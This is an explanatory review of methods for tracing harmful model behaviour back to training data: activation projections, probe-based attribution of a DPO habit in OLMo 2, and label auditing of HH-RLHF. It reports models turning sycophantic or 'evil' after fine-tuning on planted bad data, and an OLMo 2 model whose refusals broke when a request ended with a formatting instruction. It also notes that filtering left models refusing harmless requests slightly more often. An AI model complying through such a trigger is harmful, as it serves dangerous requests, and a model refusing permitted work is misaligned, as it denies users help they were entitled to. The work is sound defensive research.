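Paulo and colleagues filtered bad advice with scores computed from gradients throughout the model. Like last-layer scores, some audit methods use only one layer, but they choose an inner one and replace the query with a direction that represents the behaviour. For traits such as malice or flattery, an auditor can look for this direction in the layer's activations, which are the hidden states it produces, using a linear probe. The probe is a simple classifier that separates replies with the trait from replies without it. The simplest score for a training example is how far its activations point along the direction. Unlike hidden-state similarity, this score keeps only the part of the activations related to the trait.

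### From an influence function to a projection

*Concept Influence* derives such projections from influence functions. Write $a(q)$ for the chosen layer's activations on a reply $q$, and $v$ for the direction. The method replaces the query's loss with $v \cdot a(q)$, the strength of the trait in the reply:

$$I_v(z, q) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(q)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

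With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on $z$ should strengthen the trait. $v \cdot a(q)$ depends only on the trait, while the loss on a harmful reply also depends on words unrelated to the harm. The score still needs gradients and curvature, so it takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function.

The shortcut begins with the chain rule. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, for the query and the training example, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Then

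$$I_v(z, q) \;\approx\; -\,v^{\top} J_q J_z^{\top} g_z \;\approx\; -\,v \cdot g_z$$

The first step replaces the curvature matrix with the identity, so the score no longer accounts for how the other training examples resist changes to the weights. Weights above the chosen layer then have no effect on the score, because they cannot change $v \cdot a(q)$. The second step replaces $J_q J_z^{\top}$ with the identity. For a single linear layer with inputs $x_q$ and $x_z$, this matrix is $(x_q \cdot x_z)$ times the identity, so the step discards the similarity between the two inputs. If the inputs are orthogonal, training on $z$ cannot change the trait in that reply, but the shortened score does not reflect this because the query no longer appears in the formula.

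The vector $-g_z$ points towards activations that would make the training reply more likely. *Concept Influence* approximates it by the difference between the activations on the training reply $y$ and on the model's own reply $y'$ to the same prompt $x$. This gives a score called Projection Difference:

$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

This last step rests on intuition more than proof. Leaving out the model's own reply as well gives the Vector Filter, $v \cdot a(x, y)$, which needs no text generation but takes no account of what the model already does. Suppose two training examples have these projections:

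| Example | Training reply | Model's own reply | Vector Filter | Projection Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The Vector Filter ranks A first, although the model already replies that way and would learn little from it.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, and about 1,170 with either gradient method, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. At those speeds, scoring 200,000 conversations would take about 3, 8 and 65 hours, respectively.

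### Filtering out data that makes models "evil"

All four methods were tested by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using four datasets: conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and grade-school maths with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass, and a language model judged how "evil" or sycophantic their replies were from 0 to 100. The directions came from layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. For the two gradient methods, the queries were the fine-tuned model's own replies that the judge had rated highest for the trait.

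Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the trait score substantially, and training on only those examples raised it. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure code dataset and about 10 after training on a subset chosen by influence. Some of this increase probably comes from leaving out the harmless half.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on both models and both traits. The results for the two projections were more mixed.

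| Model and trait | Projections compared with ordinary influence functions |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Better on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on maths mistakes |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection Difference better on all four datasets |
| Llama, evil | Better overall |
| Llama, sycophancy | Better overall, with the Vector Filter strong on opinions and medical advice |

The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples for the evil trait in the maths mistakes data. This is probably because a wrong sum does not read as malicious, so its activations hardly point along the "evil" direction even if training on it makes the model worse. Projections therefore seem safest to rely on when the bad data openly shows the trait.

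The advantage over influence functions seems to come from using a direction as the query. Concept Influence uses the same kind of gradients and curvature as ordinary influence functions and changes only the query, yet it performed better. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the projection scores than ordinary influence scores did. The four methods did not include a harm classifier or a model judge, though, and a harm classifier might do as well on data that is half harmless.

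The team also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest also gave 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful for choosing data but is weaker evidence about attribution, because the evil score rose with the amount of training data, and a model trained on only 5% would probably have scored lower anyway. The difference in evil scores is also small, at 1.5 points out of 100.

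*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also compares a projection with influence functions. The researchers found a direction for unanswerable questions and used it to choose examples whose answers they rewrote. The projection worked about as well as influence scores when the new answers taught the model to answer such questions anyway, but much worse when they taught it to abstain. A natural explanation is that many examples far along the direction already contained an abstention, which left little to change. The Vector Filter has the same weakness, since it finds text that shows a behaviour, whether or not training on it would change the model.

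### Tracing a harmful habit in preference data

Researchers wrote the misaligned examples in those four datasets on purpose. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri instead traced an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. The model's developers had trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

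Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused unless the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)". With that instruction, it complied in 95 of 100 samples.

To trace the habit, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 on which only the combination of DPO and a formatting instruction produced a harmful reply. They passed both models' replies through the earlier model and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each text. The behaviour's direction is the mean difference over the 150 prompts, and each training pair has a difference of its own:

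$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(\text{DPO reply}_i) - a(\text{earlier reply}_i)\big], \qquad d = a(\text{accepted}) - a(\text{rejected})$$

The score of a pair is the cosine between $d$ and $b$. This score resembles Projection Difference but uses the rejected reply instead of the model's own.

Adding $b$ to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its replies to harmful requests without one. This is good evidence that $b$ represents this particular habit and not just harmful text in general.

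In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a crude or explicit request, often one with detailed instructions on tone, and the rejected reply refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. Xiao and Aranguri made three changes to the dataset, which has about 378,000 pairs, and repeated the DPO training after each one.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies |
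|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair that includes a reply from four chosen models | 84% |

The falls were measured on 120 real user prompts that had not been used to build the direction. Removing 8% of the data eliminated most of the behaviour, which is the clearest causal evidence. Swapping both undoes the original training and teaches refusal, so the larger fall it produced is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour.

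*From Reweighting to Rewriting* found that rewriting training examples affected safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B more than deleting them did, as it had found for abstention. On a set of harmful requests, deletion lowered the safety score only from 0.841 to 0.825. Rewriting the examples that most supported refusal so that they taught compliance lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

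The 84% result is also the best of several. Twenty language models wrote the replies in the preference data, and each ranking method ranked a different four as the worst. The most effective choice came from a variant of the score that takes the best match among the 150 separate differences. If all 20 models contributed equally, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs, more than four times as many as the first intervention did.

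### Cost and competing methods

Goodfire compared the probe with the gradient method LESS and with a model judge that ranked pairs by the difference in toxicity between the two replies. The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. An auditor who can delete or read only a few thousand pairs may therefore gain nothing from the probe.

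Scoring the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours (roughly $30) with the probe and 128 GPU-hours ($320) with the gradient method. The judge cost $500 in fees. The probe's figure excludes the work of building it, which included searching 8,000 prompts for the 150 it used. That search required generating and grading 3.2 million replies, with 100 per prompt from each of two models, both with and without a formatting instruction. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so it also needs this search, but the judge does not.

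The comparison also covers only one fairly simple gradient method, which took its gradients from a LoRA model trained on a random 5% of the pairs and did not use EK-FAC. The result shows that one layer's activations can beat a low-compute gradient method for this behaviour, but not that they beat the best full-model attribution.

Filtering had little effect on maths or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the maths score. Both interventions made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

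Success on one behaviour may not carry over to others. The forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove ordinary assistant habits from an OLMo model by filtering its fine-tuning data. The methods included probes, activation differences, EK-FAC and model judges, and none beat random removal on most behaviours. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Refusal was the main exception, which fits the success on OLMo 2.

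The same methods did work when the experimenters mixed misaligned examples into harmless data. The judge performed best and the probe came second. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the assistant habits. The model may have learned these habits before fine-tuning, in which case no set of fine-tuning examples fully caused them.

### Checking preference labels against similar examples

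An audit can also look for bad labels without starting from a behaviour. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audits HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of replies. Its method uses the model's output probabilities, so it needs neither gradients nor a chosen layer.

A Shapley value is an example's average contribution to a result over all the groups it could join. Here the result is the log-probability of a preference label $y$ when the prompt includes other labelled examples as demonstrations. Averaging over all groups takes too long, so Song and colleagues keep only the first-order term, the effect of one demonstration $j$ on its own:

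$$\Delta_j = \log p(y \mid j, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.6 before it is shown a similar pair and 0.3 after, the effect is $\log 0.3 - \log 0.6 \approx -0.69$, a sign that the two labels may conflict. For each pair, the method averages this effect over the 15 most similar pairs and compares the result with the averages for the pair's neighbours.

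Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 of 160,800 training pairs with the most extreme scores, both low and high. At the low end, similar examples make the recorded choice less plausible. At the high end, the model rates the choice as implausible until it is given examples. Another language model then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and confirmed 3,873 faulty records. It found fault with 32.4% of flagged pairs, compared with 14.9% of random ones.

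The scores measure what an example does in a prompt, which may differ from what it does in training. Jiao, Gao and colleagues found in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* that the two kinds of score can agree well, depending on how similar the data are. Song and colleagues give some direct evidence from a DPO run. Early in training, the upcoming weight update worked against 56.7% of the confirmed errors, compared with 37.0% of clean pairs. The training loss partway through the run identified errors slightly better than the in-context score, but it is available only after training has begun.

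They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the dataset. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs for which DPO shifted the model towards the reply labelled as preferred. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels they had corrected.

| Training data | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors removed | 68.76% | 71.83% |
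| Nearly all flagged pairs removed, without a judge | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Reversed labels flipped, other errors removed | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The largest gain on the original test set is 0.51 percentage points, or about 44 of 8,535 pairs. A second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%, so the difference between runs is nearly as large as the gain. The largest gain on the corrected pairs is 3.5 points, or five pairs.

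A replication with five seeds per dataset gives firmer evidence that repair helps on the corrected pairs. Each run resumed from a shared checkpoint for the last 254 of 1,254 training steps. Accuracy on the corrected pairs was 3.6 points higher with repaired data, and every run on repaired data beat every run on unrepaired data. On the full test set with corrected labels, the gain was only 0.15 points, so repair seems to help mainly on the kind of pair it targets.

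### Finding, explaining and clearing

An auditor may want a list of bad examples, an explanation of a behaviour, or assurance that a dataset is clean. A list is the easiest to test because someone can check the flagged examples. The HH-RLHF audit used a language model to check them, but on the test set, three language-model judges all agreed on only 48% of the pairs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) avoids disputed labels by testing retrieval on planted harmful data, backdoors and false knowledge.

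An auditor who wants to explain a behaviour needs a retraining test instead. The OLMo 2 experiment was such a test for a naturally occurring habit, and *Concept Influence* ran one for planted data. Developers have uses for such explanations. For example, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Anthropic found certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

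An explanation should also identify what the responsible examples have in common. For a violent reply about revenge, *Concept Influence* grouped the influential data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many interpretable parts. The data found with ordinary influence functions formed groups about tax relief and legal terms, while the data found with a direction for "evil" formed groups about criminality and conspiracy theories. Filtering by the "evil" direction's groups and retraining also changed the model's evil score more than filtering by the other groups, which suggests that they identify data that affects the behavior.

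None of these experiments tests whether a method can show that a dataset is clean. If the random sample from HH-RLHF is representative, the judge would find fault with about 24,000 of the 160,800 training pairs. The audit confirmed only about one-sixth that many. Removing the top-ranked pairs from OLMo 2's data left 37% of the harmful replies. A probe detects only the behaviour that its direction represents, so a low score for "evil" does not rule out sycophancy or a hidden trigger.

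In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audit a preference dataset without starting from a particular behaviour. They pass the dataset through a model before training and test which sparse-autoencoder features differ between accepted and rejected replies. These differences predict what DPO will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports an $R^2$ of 0.9 between predicted and learned behaviour.

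On a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, the method found problems that few people would think to test for. One was flattery in replies to nonsensical physics questions, which general sycophancy tests had missed. Another was a group of pairs requesting stories in which fish die from a character's flatulence; the accepted reply was the story and the rejected one was a refusal. The interventions only partly removed the physics flattery and a tendency to invent web links.

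To check their method, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits, such as mentioning goblins, in 5% of the prompts. Their interventions substantially reduced these traits, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse ones such as overconfidence. But the experimenters knew what they had planted. To test whether the method can clear a dataset for use, one team could plant several behaviours, or none, and a second team that does not know which could decide whether the dataset is safe. The number of contaminated datasets the second team approved would measure how far to trust a clean result.
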